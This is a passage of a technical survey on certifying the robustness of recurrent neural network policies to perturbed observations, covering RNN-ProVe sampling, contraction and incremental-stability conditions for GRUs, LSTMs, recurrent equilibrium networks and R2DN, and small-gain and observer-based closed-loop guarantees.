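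A finite controller makes perturbed observations easy to handle, although Carr and colleagues did not consider them. If an adversary may replace each observation with any from a permitted list, then once the controller is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its states are pairs of environment state and controller node, and a model checker can compute the adversary's best attack exactly. The result would again hold only for the controller. More recent work on extracting controllers, such as *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also covers agents that do not know which of several models describes their environment.

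### Sampling feasible hidden states with RNN-ProVe

Marzari and Marchesini obtained their collision rates for feasible and arbitrary hidden states with RNN-ProVe. This method leaves the network unchanged and estimates how common bad decisions are, without trying to rule them out. For a chosen state of the environment, it considers the hidden states the policy could have on reaching it and estimates what share of them would lead to a forbidden action, such as moving into an obstacle.

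The feasibility classifier learns from pairs of environment states and hidden states recorded during training. For each state to be checked, the method draws hidden states uniformly, keeps those the classifier accepts, runs the policy on each one with the clean observation, and counts the forbidden actions. Hidden states recorded early in training come from a network with different weights. Unless the recorded histories are replayed through the final network, the classifier may learn to accept hidden states that the final policy never produces.

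The experiments used GRU policies. For comparison, Marzari and Marchesini adapted POPQORN's linear bounds into an exact calculation and sampled hidden states without the classifier. The table gives results for a million samples. In the box-pushing task, two agents must push together, and the result shown is for the agent with the higher violation rate.

| Task | GRU entries | Samples accepted | All samples | Exact baseline | RNN-ProVe | Stated margin |
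|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 127,359 | 23.87% | 1.44% | 1.42% | ±1.0 points |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 110,293 | 21.24% | 13.01% | 13.37% | ±1.05 |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | 127,015 | 4.94% | timed out | 0.79% | ±2.61 |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | 41,061 | not reported | not reported | 1.18% | ±1.76 |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | 65,027 | not reported | not reported | 1.73% | ±2.12 |

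The baseline took 223 seconds on the smallest grid and 1,051 seconds on the next, and hit a 45-minute limit on the largest. RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds in every case, excluding classifier training. On the 4 × 4 grid, the baseline used an exact feasibility test. It gave 1.43% when it used the learned classifier instead, so the classifier made little difference there. On the 8 × 8 grid, the baseline used the same classifier as RNN-ProVe, so their agreement is not evidence that the classifier was right. In the last three rows, the stated margin is larger than the estimate, so the data are compatible with a rate of zero.

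### The hardness claim

Marzari and Marchesini justify sampling by proving that the exact calculation is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The proof fixes the observation and treats the hidden state as the input of a feed-forward network. Earlier work had shown that measuring the share of inputs that produce a given output is #P-hard for such networks.

This argument lets the hidden state range over the whole space, so it shows little about the feasible part. It is also a worst-case argument. Marzari and Marchesini conclude that the exact calculation is infeasible for any non-trivial policy. That doesn't follow, and their own baseline completed the calculation on two of the grids. In tasks with finitely many observations and actions, such as theirs, a short episode may also have few enough histories to list them all, which they recommend for very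 small problems.

### What the sampling bound covers

The guarantee rests on Hoeffding's inequality. To estimate a share to within e, with a probability of at most p of missing by more, it is enough to draw

N ≥ ln(2/p) / (2e²)

independent samples. The total margin is the sum of this sampling error, the classifier's measured error rate and the uncertainty in that rate. For a margin of five percentage points at 99.9% confidence, Marzari and Marchesini allow 1 point for the classifier's error rate and 2 points for each of the others. This takes about 10,400 hidden states to test the policy and as many labelled examples to test the classifier. The margins in the table are for 99% confidence and match the formula only if the two samples were equally large, which for the 4 × 4 grid means about 127,000 labelled examples.

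RNN-ProVe's estimate can fall outside the margin that the theorem guarantees. The theorem guarantees that the estimate is within the margin of the fraction of the whole hidden space, by volume, that is feasible and violating. But RNN-ProVe divides the number of violations by the number of accepted samples, not by the number of all samples. On the 4 × 4 grid, the classifier accepted 12.7% of samples and 1.42% of those were violations, so violations made up 0.18% of the whole space. The reported 1.42% is 1.24 points higher, which exceeds the margin of 1.0. On the 8 × 8 grid, violations made up 1.47% of the whole space and the reported figure is 13.37%, a gap of almost 12 points against a margin of 1.05.

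If the estimate is read as a share of the feasible hidden states, the sampling part of the theorem holds, but the part about the classifier does not. If the classifier is wrong on a fraction q of the whole space and accepts a fraction A, its mistakes can shift the rate among accepted states by up to q/A. With A at about 12%, each percentage point of classifier error can shift that rate by up to about eight points. The corrected margins are roughly 4.5 points for the 4 × 4 grid, 5.3 for the 8 × 8 grid and 17 for the 16 × 16 grid. Even these margins assume that the classifier's error rate was measured on hidden states drawn uniformly from the whole space, but its feasible examples came from training runs.

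Volume is also an awkward measure here because a deterministic network with finitely many observations and actions can reach only finitely many hidden states in an episode of limited length. A finite set of points has zero volume, so by the paper's own definition the share of violations is zero for every policy. The 12.7% of samples that the classifier accepts must lie almost entirely in regions around reachable hidden states. The estimate therefore describes how the policy acts on hidden states that resemble those from training.

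The violating share of the volume also does not measure how often the policy collides in use. If a policy always arrives at a certain cell with the same hidden state, and this state makes it crash, the share may be tiny even though every episode ends in a collision. Running the policy estimates the collision frequency directly. By the same inequality, 10,000 independent episodes give it to within 1.6 percentage points at 99% confidence.

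The estimated violation rate also gives no guarantee against an adversary. A deliberate attack can steer the policy's memory towards the small share of hidden states that cause a collision, even if the rate indicates robustness to noisy interactions, as Marzari and Marchesini suggest. Recording hidden states from attacked runs would not solve this, because a low average rate over hidden states does not limit how often an adversary can reach the bad ones.

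## Recurrent networks that provably forget perturbations

Bound propagation and closed-loop verification take an already trained network and follow its hidden state step by step. A designer can instead build a network whose memory fades at a known rate. A short formula then bounds the combined effect of all past perturbations, however long the episode lasts. These methods come from control theory, where engineers use recurrent networks to model machines and industrial plants, so most of the experiments test prediction rather than policies.

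### Contraction, incremental stability and gain

Suppose two copies of a network start in different hidden states and then receive the same inputs. The network is contracting if the copies always converge exponentially. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, require numbers K and α, with α below 1, such that

‖h_t − h'_t‖ ≤ K α^t ‖h_0 − h'_0‖

for all starting states and all input sequences. The number α is the contraction rate. The overshoot K is at least 1 and allows the difference to grow for a while before it shrinks. If an adversary corrupts the memory and then stops, contraction guarantees that the damage fades, whatever observations follow.

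Incremental input-to-state stability also allows the inputs to differ. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, define it by

‖h_t − h'_t‖ ≤ β(‖h_0 − h'_0‖, t) + φ(largest input difference so far),

where β falls to 0 as t grows, and φ is an increasing function with φ(0) = 0. A small perturbation at every step can therefore move the hidden state only a limited distance. The word "incremental" matters here. Ordinary input-to-state stability limits the size of the hidden state, without comparing two runs. A tanh network always has a bounded hidden state, yet, as Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, point out, it can still be chaotic, with nearby runs rapidly moving apart.

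Incremental gain compares outputs instead of hidden states. A network has a gain of at most γ (here unrelated to the discount factor) if two runs from the same starting state always satisfy

√(Σ ‖y_t − y'_t‖²) ≤ γ √(Σ ‖o_t − o'_t‖²).

A network can forget quickly and still be very sensitive. The memory h_t = 0.5 h_{t-1} + 1000 o_t halves every old error at each step, but its gain is 2,000. The running total h_t = h_{t-1} + o_t has no finite gain, because an error in it never decays and adds to the left-hand side at every step. If the output ignored this total, the gain would be 0, although the memory still would not contract.

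### A bound for any number of steps

The central result needs two constants. Suppose that one update shrinks any difference between hidden states by at least a factor α, and stretches any difference between observations by at most a factor L:

‖f(h, o) − f(h', o)‖ ≤ α ‖h − h'‖ and ‖f(h, o) − f(h, o')‖ ≤ L ‖o − o'‖.

Let e_t be the distance between the hidden states of the nominal and perturbed runs while both receive the same clean observations, apart from perturbations of length at most ε. By the triangle inequality, the old difference contributes at most α e_{t-1} and the new perturbation at most Lε, so e_t ≤ α e_{t-1} + Lε. Both runs start from the same hidden state, which gives

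e_t ≤ Lε (1 + α + α² + …) = Lε/(1 − α).

If the adversary perturbs only one observation, the deviation k steps later is at most α^k Lε. For a total Euclidean budget B, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the deviation by LB/√(1 − α²).

The rotating memory from the discussion of interval bounds shows the advantage. Its deviations shrink by 10% per step in Euclidean length, so α = 0.9. If the adversary can shift both entries by ε, each perturbation has length ε√2, and the hidden state never moves by more than 14.1ε. The true limit for either entry is 12.0ε, while interval arithmetic gave a bound of 453ε after 20 steps.

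To turn the bound into a sequence certificate, suppose that action i has the score s_i = w_i · h_t + d_i. The nominal action a stays ahead of every other action j if

ε < (1 − α)/L × (s_a − s_j)/‖w_a − w_j‖.

With α = 0.9, L = 1, a score gap of 0.8 and ‖w_a − w_j‖ = 2, the certificate covers perturbations below 0.04, whereas a per-step certificate would allow 0.4. The calculation takes one ordinary run of the network and a few divisions, and the factor (1 − α)/L is the same at every step. The score gap varies along the run, so the smallest gap determines the largest certified perturbation for the whole episode.

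As with any sequence certificate, the actions must be discrete and the environment deterministic. With continuous actions, the closed loop may not contract even if the policy does.

A bound γ on the network's gain suits a limit B on the total perturbation over an episode. If the network outputs the action scores, the perturbation cannot change the chosen action when the gap between the top two scores exceeds √2 γB. If the limit applies to each step instead, this certificate weakens in longer episodes because the total perturbation can grow.

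### Overshoot and weighted distances

Some memories forget every error eventually but let it grow first. Manchester and colleagues use a linear memory with two entries, p and q, that updates as

p' = 0.5p + 2q, q' = 0.

An error of 1 in q becomes an error of 2 in p one step later and halves at each step after that, so no α below 1 works for plain Euclidean length. But if errors in q count four times as much as errors in p, each update reduces the weighted length of the error to at most 0.71 of its previous value.

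In general, the weighted length of a difference Δ is √(ΔᵀPΔ), where P is a positive definite matrix. Converting back to plain length introduces the overshoot factor

K = √(largest eigenvalue of P / smallest eigenvalue of P),

and the bound becomes K L ε/(1 − α). In the example K is 4, so perturbations of length ε at every step can move the memory by at most 13.7ε. The true maximum is 5.1ε. A certificate that left out K would allow only 3.4ε and would be unsound.

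Papers also define the rate differently. *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2023) applies α to a function that behaves like a squared distance, so the distance itself shrinks only by √α. For a stated rate of 0.81, the correct factor 1/(1 − √α) is 10. Putting 0.81 directly into 1/(1 − α) gives 5.3, which again makes the certificate unsound.

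### Norms and eigenvalues

A plain recurrent network updates its state by h_t = tanh(W h_{t-1} + U o_t + b). Since tanh never increases the difference between two inputs, the constants are α = ‖W‖ and L = ‖U‖, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Keeping ‖W‖ below 1 during training guarantees contraction. The survey *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) lists a similar norm condition for echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are random and fixed.

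The memory of a linear recurrence, h_t = A h_{t-1} + B o_t, contracts if and only if every eigenvalue of A is below 1 in absolute value. Enforcing this during training is awkward because the set of such matrices is not convex. The memory with p and q above has a largest eigenvalue of 0.5, and so does its mirror image, p' = 0, q' = 2p + 0.5q. Their average has an eigenvalue of 1.25, so small errors in the averaged memory grow. So a training step from one stable network toward another can land on an unstable one.

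A diagonal A avoids both this problem and the overshoot. Each entry of the memory has its own factor a, and writing a = exp(−e^v) keeps a between 0 and 1 for every real number v. Linear recurrences of this kind are central to structured state-space models, which language-model researchers use for long sequences. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) reports that these researchers found built-in stability critical for preventing divergence on long inputs. Control researchers have designed versions that also guarantee a gain, but have not yet tested them at scale.

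A network can pass the eigenvalue test and still not have a useful certificate. If its largest factor is 0.999, its memory contracts, but perturbations at every step can accumulate to as much as 1,000 times the effect of a single one.

### GRU and LSTM conditions

In a full GRU, a second gate r_t scales the old hidden state before it enters the candidate:

c_t = tanh(W_c o_t + U_c (r_t ⊙ h_{t-1}) + b_c).

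The condition that Bonassi and colleagues derive can be written, with z_t as the share of the candidate in the new state, as

‖U_c‖ (r_max + ¼‖U_r‖) + (1 + c_max) ‖U_z‖/(4 z_min) < 1.

Here U_r and U_z are the weights through which the old state affects the two gates, and each norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights. The entries of r_t and c_t are at most r_max and c_max, respectively, and the entries of z_t are at least z_min. These three bounds follow from the weights if observations lie between −1 and 1. The factor ¼ is the maximum slope of the logistic function.

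An old error can feed back into the state in two ways, and the condition has a term for each. The error can enter the new candidate (the U_c term), or it can change the gate and so alter the mix of old state and candidate (the U_z term). The second term is divided by z_min, which makes it very restrictive for a network with a long memory. If the gate can fall to 0.0025, ‖U_z‖ must be below 0.01, so the gate has to depend almost entirely on the current observation. In a MinGRU, the gate and the candidate depend only on the current observation, so both terms vanish.

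Even then, a gate of 0.0025 keeps 99.75% of an old error at each step, so the rate α is at least 0.9975 and the factor 1/(1 − α) is at least 400.

Bonassi and colleagues warn that their general condition may be very conservative. The version above is less strict because it assumes that the hidden state starts between −1 and 1, as it normally does. Standard training software does not handle such constraints, so Bonassi and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss whenever the network violates the condition. The trained weights still need to be checked, because the penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out.

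In an LSTM, an error can pass back and forth between the cell state and the output. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) represents this exchange with a 2 × 2 matrix, computed from upper limits on the gates and the cell state and from the norms of the recurrent weights. The network is incrementally stable if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, ρ, is below 1. One diagonal entry is the largest possible value of the forget gate, so ρ is at least that large. If a cell can keep 99% of its content, ρ is at least 0.99.

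The limits on the gates depend on how large the hidden state can get, which depends on the gates. Earlier work assumed the hidden state could reach its full range of −1 to 1. Yoshihara and colleagues start from the same assumption, compute the limits on the gates, use them to narrow the range of the hidden state, and repeat. For 20 networks with random weights, 20 rounds reduced ρ by 32% on average, and the guarantee then covered all 20. The extra rounds made much less difference for trained networks that predicted water levels in a pair of connected tanks.

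*Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems with Gated Recurrent Neural Network-based Virtual Sensors* (2025) also describes the existing LSTM conditions as conservative. Conditions based on matrix inequalities can be less restrictive than those based on norms, and *An incremental input-to-state stability condition for a generic class of recurrent neural networks* (2022) gives a matrix inequality condition for a broad family of networks.

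### Recovery time

Yoshihara and colleagues also ask how long an LSTM takes to recover after its inputs return to normal. They define the recovery time as the number of steps until the output stays within a tolerance of its nominal value. Their upper bound needs only the weights, and for one layer it grows roughly as

T ≈ ln(D/e)/ln(1/ρ),

where e is the tolerance and D is the largest output difference that a corrupted memory could cause. If D is 1,000 times the tolerance, the formula gives 66 steps for ρ = 0.9 and 688 for ρ = 0.99. This guarantee does not depend on the size of the perturbations, provided that the inputs stay within their permitted range, so it also covers a sensor that fails completely for a few seconds.

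Penalizing ρ during training lets the designer choose the recovery time. In the water-tank experiment, lowering the target for ρ from 0.9 to 0.5 tended to shorten recovery but increase the prediction error. Yoshihara and colleagues expect the loss of accuracy to grow and the bound to become looser on tasks that need long memory. Their network predicted water levels rather than choosing actions, so the experiment doesn't measure how much return a policy would lose.

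### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Norm conditions treat every part of an update as if it pushed in the same direction. Consider

h_t = 0.5 h_{t-1} − tanh(h_{t-1} + o_t).

Adding the sensitivities of the two terms gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so a norm test rejects this memory. But the terms have opposite signs, so the slope with respect to h_{t-1} always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and any difference in h at least halves at each step.

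Revay and colleagues designed recurrent equilibrium networks to take account of such cancellations. In the notation used here, the network updates as

h_t = A h_{t-1} + B₁ w_t + B₂ o_t + b_h

w_t = σ(D₁ w_t + C h_{t-1} + D₂ o_t + b_w),

where σ is an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1. The vector w_t appears on both sides of its equation, so the network has to solve for it at every step. In return, this one equation can represent a feed-forward network with many layers.

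The proof of contraction compares two runs with the same observations. Let Δh and Δw be their differences in hidden state and in w_t, and let Δv = CΔh + D₁Δw be the difference in what enters the activations. Because the slopes lie between 0 and 1, each Δw_i has the same sign as Δv_i and is no larger, so Δw_i (Δv_i − Δw_i) is never negative. The network contracts if there is a positive definite P and there are positive weights λ_i such that, for all Δh and Δw that are not both zero,

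ΔhᵀPΔh − (AΔh + B₁Δw)ᵀP(AΔh + B₁Δw) > 2 Σ λ_i Δw_i (Δv_i − Δw_i).

The right-hand side is at least 0 for any actual pair of runs, so the weighted distance must shrink. Because all terms are quadratic, the condition is a matrix inequality that standard solvers can check. In the scalar example, setting P = 1 and λ = 1 reduces the condition to 0.75Δh² − ΔhΔw + Δw² > 0, which holds unless Δh and Δw are both 0.

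Checking this inequality after every training step would be slow. Revay and colleagues instead construct the weights so that it always holds. The linear memory h_t = a h_{t-1} + o_t shows the idea. Take any 2 × 2 matrix X, add a tiny multiple of the identity to XXᵀ to obtain a positive definite matrix H, and set

a = −2H₁₂/(H₁₁ + H₂₂).

Because H is positive definite, |H₁₂| is less than √(H₁₁H₂₂), which is at most (H₁₁ + H₂₂)/2, so |a| is less than 1 for every X. The full construction does the same with a larger matrix and obtains A, B₁, C and D₁ from its blocks. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust the entries of X without constraints, and the network remains contracting throughout training.

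Every contracting network of this type also has a finite gain, and an extended inequality lets the designer choose a limit on it. Revay and colleagues tested several limits on a benchmark that predicts vibrations of an F-16 aircraft from the signal driving a shaker on its wing. They also searched for the pair of inputs that produced the largest gain:

| Gain limit | Largest gain found | Prediction error |
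|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none | 91.0 | 16.2% |

At low gain limits, the guarantee is close to the worst case found. However, cutting the gain to a tenth nearly doubles the error. In a separate attack with a total size of 0.05, a plain recurrent network had a gain of 980 and an LSTM had a gain of 290. Even without a gain limit, a contracting network was less sensitive than either and slightly more accurate than the LSTM.

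Another experiment tests forgetting directly. The network estimates 51 values of a simulated chemical reaction along a line, from one sensor in the middle and the known value at the ends. It starts with an estimate of 0 everywhere, while the true value is 1. Its error quickly falls close to zero, but a plain simulation of the reaction started from the same wrong values never converges to the true ones. The sensor readings were clean. For an estimator whose one-step predictions are off by at most η, Revay and colleagues prove that the final error is at most 2Kη/(1 − α), which has the same form as the bound for perturbed observations. (Bayesian filters can forget a wrong initial belief in a similar way.)

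### R2DN

Solving for w_t is slow on graphics processors. In the variant that Barbara and colleagues used for comparison, D₁ has entries only below its diagonal, so the network can compute w_t one entry at a time, but not in parallel, because each entry depends on the previous ones. Their R2DN (robust recurrent deep network) sets D₁ to zero and replaces the single activation function with a feed-forward network.

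Contraction then follows from a small-gain argument. The feed-forward part never increases the distance between two inputs, and the linear part, which holds the memory, has a gain below 1 from the feed-forward network's output back to its input. A difference therefore shrinks as it circulates between the two parts. Designers can use any feed-forward architecture with a suitable guarantee, including convolutional networks for images, which would be hard to build into the equation for w_t.

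Barbara and colleagues measured the average time for one step, or for a whole image in the last two tasks:

| Task | Equilibrium network | R2DN | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft vibrations | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4× |
| State estimation | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0× |
| Feedback control | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7× |
| Digits, 784 pixels | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3× |
| Photographs, 1,024 pixels | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5× |

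These figures exceed the abstract's claim of "up to an order of magnitude", which also covers training. All measurements come from a GPU, which is particularly inefficient at computing entries one after another, so the advantage could be smaller on a CPU. R2DN was slightly less accurate on aircraft vibrations and photographs but better at state estimation.

The experiments used networks that contract but have no chosen limit on gain. Barbara and colleagues describe a version with such a limit, but leave its evaluation to future work. That version omits the direct linear connection from input to output, so it may lose accuracy when the limit is tight. The speed results therefore do not show how well R2DN performs with a useful robustness guarantee.

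### The cost of forgetting

Fast forgetting makes a certificate stronger but erases information the agent needs. Suppose an agent with memory h_t = α h_{t-1} + o_t receives a cue of +1 or −1, followed by zeros, and has to report the cue's sign k steps later. An adversary has been shifting every observation by up to ε since long before the cue.

By the time of the report, the cue contributes only α^k to the memory. The perturbations can contribute up to ε/(1 − α) with the opposite sign, so the answer is certain to be correct only if

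ε < α^k (1 − α).

A small α loses the cue, and a large α accumulates too many old perturbations. The best choice is α = k/(k + 1).

| Delay k | Limit with α = 0.5 | With α = 0.9 | With α = 0.99 | Best α | Limit with best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.0095 | 0.833 | 0.067 |
| 50 | almost 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0061 | 0.980 | 0.0073 |
| 500 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.00007 | 0.998 | 0.0007 |

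For long delays, the best limit is about 0.37/k. Amplifying the observations would not help, because it strengthens the cue and the perturbations equally. If the episode and the perturbations start with the cue, as in the T-maze, a memory with α = 1 is best and tolerates perturbations below 1/(k + 1), or 0.0196 for k = 50. Perturbations from before the cue therefore reduce the limit by a factor of about 2.7.

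The limit α^k(1 − α) also applies to every certificate that uses only α and L, even if the network is nonlinear and has many hidden entries. The two cues differ by 2, so k steps later their hidden states are at most 2Lα^k apart. The certificate surrounds each state with a ball of radius Lε/(1 − α). If the balls overlap, some hidden state could have come from either cue, so no decision rule is guaranteed to give the right answer. The balls can stay apart only if ε is below α^k(1 − α).

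A network may tolerate larger perturbations than this certificate can prove. For instance, a memory can keep the last k + 1 observations in separate entries and shift them by one place at each step. After exactly k steps, the network reads the cue from the last entry, and the answer is correct for any ε below 1. This memory is linear and forgets everything after k + 1 steps, but it needs one entry for each step of delay. A network can also ignore observations smaller than 0.5 before they enter the memory, which works for a clear cue but discards useful information that arrives in small amounts. In both cases, the verifier has to examine the network's structure, for example with bound propagation.

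*Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) shows that feed-forward networks can approximate stable recurrent networks well. If two histories agree over the last k steps, the distance between their hidden states is at most Kα^k times the largest possible distance. With α = 0.9, K = 1 and a largest distance of 2, the hidden states are less than 0.01 apart after 51 shared steps. A policy that sees the last 51 frames can therefore reproduce the memory almost exactly. Miller and Hardt add that a recurrent model must be unstable if no feed-forward network can approximate it.

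*Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) finds a similar link for small errors in a network's weights. When the influence of old inputs on the learning target decayed polynomially, larger networks tolerated only smaller errors. Linear targets whose memory decays exponentially do not cause this problem.

A contracting network can still have a long memory, because α may be very close to 1. The contracting networks in the R2DN experiments process images one pixel at a time, which takes 784 steps for a digit. For 1% of the first pixel's effect to remain at the end, α must be about 0.994, which makes the factor 1/(1 − α) about 170.

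### Memories with several stable states

A memory does not have to fade in order to remove errors. Consider the single tanh unit

h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1} + o_t).

Without input, the unit has stable resting values at about 0.96 and −0.96, so it can store one bit. Near either value, the unit shrinks an error to about a sixth of its size at each step. Near 0, it doubles the difference between two states, so they may end up at opposite values.

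If the unit is at 0.96 and every observation is shifted by −0.5, it settles at 0.80 and returns to 0.96 once the perturbations stop. A shift of −0.6 brings it below 0 after 12 steps, and it then moves to −0.96 and stays there, even if all later observations are clean. Only negative shifts larger than about 0.53 in magnitude can cause this permanent change.

Such a unit cannot be contracting. If two copies start at 0.96 and −0.96 and receive only zero inputs, they never get closer, whereas contraction in any metric would force them together. The constructions for recurrent equilibrium networks and R2DN therefore cannot produce this unit. A network that must hold a bit indefinitely without further input cannot be globally contracting.

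It can still have a certificate for any number of steps. If h_{t-1} lies between 0.8 and 1 and the observation lies between −0.5 and 0.5, then h_t is at least tanh(1.6 − 0.5), or just over 0.8, and it is always below 1. The range from 0.8 to 1 is therefore an inductive invariant, so this one check proves that the stored bit survives perturbations of up to 0.5 at every future step. In a larger network, the errors that other units pass to this one count towards the same 0.5.

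The cue task also requires a state for "no cue yet". An idealised memory with three stable states starts at 0, then adds each observation to its current value and rounds the result to −1, 0 or 1. With ε below 0.5, the adversary cannot move it away from 0 before the cue, prevent it from storing the cue or change it afterwards. The tolerance is 0.5 for every delay, nearly 70 times the linear memory's limit at k = 50. No policy can do better without knowing when the cue appears, because at ε = 0.5 a weakened cue and an altered zero can look identical.

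A single perturbation above 0.5, such as 0.6, in an empty part of the corridor makes the rounding memory store a false cue, and clean observations of zero never erase it. A contracting memory would recover from the same error, or from a much larger one, within a predictable time. The backdoored LSTM of Yang and colleagues showed that such a change can persist in a trained agent. A multistable memory is therefore better suited to small perturbations at every step, and a contracting memory to rare, large sensor failures followed by clean readings.

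## Stability guarantees for recurrent controllers in a feedback loop

The effect of a perturbation on a contracting policy fades as long as later observations are clean. In a closed loop they usually aren't, because a changed action alters what the policy observes next. The error can grow as it passes around the loop, even if errors in the policy and the environment would each decay quickly on their own.

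For example, take an environment (a "plant" in control engineering) with the update s_{t+1} = 0.5 s_t + a_t. The policy observes the state, has the memory h_t = 0.5 h_{t-1} + o_t, and takes the action a_t = k h_t. On its own, each of the plant and the memory halves an old error at every step. In the closed loop, errors eventually shrink by 22% per step with k = 0.1 but grow by 31% per step with k = 0.5.

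### The small-gain condition

A limit on the incremental gains rules out such growth. Suppose the policy's gain from observations to actions is at most γ_π, and the plant's gain from actions to clean observations is at most γ_P. Let Δo and Δa be the differences between the nominal and the perturbed run in clean observations and in actions, with lengths that combine all steps so far. Then

‖Δa‖ ≤ γ_π (‖Δo‖ + ‖δ‖) and ‖Δo‖ ≤ γ_P ‖Δa‖.

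If γ_π γ_P is below 1, which is the small-gain condition, the two inequalities together give

‖Δo‖ ≤ γ_π γ_P / (1 − γ_π γ_P) × ‖δ‖.

In the example, the gains are 2k and 2, so the condition requires k < 0.25. At k = 0.1, the state deviates by at most two thirds of the total perturbation. The bound holds for continuous actions and any number of steps.

The small-gain condition ignores the sign of the feedback. With a_t = −k h_t, the policy pushes the state back towards 0, and the loop is stable up to k = 2.25, nine times the small-gain limit. The condition also does not apply to a plant that is unstable by itself, such as a pendulum balanced upright, because its gain is not finite.

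### A network that reacts to surprises

In 2023, Barbara and colleagues avoided this limit with a nonlinear version of the Youla parameterization, a method from the 1970s for describing all stabilising controllers of a linear plant. Their policy has three parts. An observer, which is a model of the plant running inside the controller, updates an estimate ŝ_t of the true state. A base controller b, which already stabilises the plant, chooses an action from this estimate. A contracting network adds a correction q_t, and its input is the difference between the measured and the predicted output:

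ŝ_{t+1} = f_o(ŝ_t, a_t, o_t)

v_t = o_t − g(ŝ_t)

a_t = b(ŝ_t) + q_t

Control engineers call v_t the innovation, or more informally the surprise. The policy's memory consists of the estimate ŝ_t and the network's hidden state.

In the example, the plant needs no base controller, and the observer can be a copy of the plant, ŝ_{t+1} = 0.5 ŝ_t + a_t. Subtracting this from the plant's update removes the action, so the estimation error e_t = s_t − ŝ_t halves at each step. The network cannot influence its own input, and the loop is stable for every k, including k = 0.5, which made it unstable before.

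The loop can still be sensitive to perturbed observations. A perturbation enters the surprise directly, the network can amplify it by a factor of 2k, and the plant can double the result. The state may therefore deviate by 4k times the total perturbation, which is twice the perturbation at k = 0.5 and 200 times at k = 50. A designer who wants robustness as well as stability has to limit the network's gain.

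The theorem for nonlinear plants rests on four assumptions:

1. The plant, observer and base controller together form a contracting loop. Its incremental gain from known external inputs, such as a reference signal, to states and actions is finite.
2. An observer that starts at the true state reproduces the plant exactly.
3. The observer is contracting and has a finite incremental gain.
4. All functions have limited slopes, and the plant's update is differentiable in the state.

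Under these assumptions, any contracting network with a finite gain leaves the whole loop contracting, apart from a transient that depends on the starting conditions. The loop also keeps a finite incremental gain from known external inputs.

The proof first shows that the observer's estimate converges exponentially to the plant's true trajectory, whatever the actions are, because that trajectory also solves the observer's equations. The observer's prediction errors therefore fade in any two runs, so the network's inputs converge. Because the network is contracting, its corrections converge too. The base loop also contracts, so the states converge as well.

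### How a disturbance breaks contraction

The theorem covers known inputs only. Barbara and colleagues show with a scalar example that an unknown disturbance d can destroy contraction:

s_{t+1} = 0.5 sin(s_t) + a_t + d, ŝ_{t+1} = 0.5 sin(ŝ_t) + a_t, a_t = 10(s_t − ŝ_t).

With d = 0, all runs converge. With d = 1 at every step, the runs settle on different trajectories depending on where they started. The estimation error no longer disappears, and its size depends on the state because the slope of the sine varies. The action changes the state and therefore the next surprise, which closes the feedback loop that the construction was meant to avoid.

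Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, give a piecewise-linear example where this is easy to calculate. Without a reference signal, the plant is s_{t+1} = 0.5|s_t| + a_t + w, the observer follows the same equation without the disturbance w, and the correction is a_t = min(2.5 − 5v_t, 0). With w = 2, a run that starts at s = 0 and ŝ = −1 settles at s = −1.44. With the two starting values swapped, the state instead cycles forever through about −9.33, 6.31 and −0.92.

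For an agent under attack, this means that a single perturbed observation can have a permanent effect. If the loop has settled at −1.44 and one reading is 0.84 too low, the loop moves to the cycle and stays there, even though all later readings are correct. The closed loop retains the effect of the false reading even though the correction in this example has no memory and the effects of past inputs fade in both the plant and the observer on their own.

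*React to Surprises* sorts out when contraction survives, assuming an exact model and a contracting network with finite gain:

| Plant | Observations | Unknown disturbances | Guarantee for the closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Partial, possibly noisy | Allowed | Contraction and finite incremental gain |
| Nonlinear | Exact full state | Allowed on the state | Contraction and finite incremental gain |
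| Nonlinear | Partial | None, correct initial estimate | Contraction and finite incremental gain |
| Nonlinear | Partial | None, wrong initial estimate | Exponential convergence after a transient |
| Nonlinear | Partial, possibly noisy | Allowed | Deviations stay within a tube |

The second row applies only when every reading is exact, so a nonlinear system with perturbed observations belongs in the last row even if its full state is observed.

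The tube is still useful because the observer's error stays below a multiple of the largest disturbance, however strongly the network reacts. In the piecewise-linear example, the error at each step is at most 2 plus half the previous error, so in the long run it cannot exceed 4. If the nominal run has no disturbances and the initial estimate is correct, the perturbed run deviates from it by at most a constant times the total perturbation. If the nominal run also has wind, the bound includes a wind term that does not shrink with the perturbation, so even a very small false reading might move the system to another trajectory inside the tube.

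Barbara and colleagues also prove that, for linear plants and exactly observed nonlinear ones, the construction can represent every controller that gives a contracting loop with finite incremental gain. For partially observed nonlinear plants, they prove this only for certain forms of observer and base controller.

### Small gain with an imperfect model

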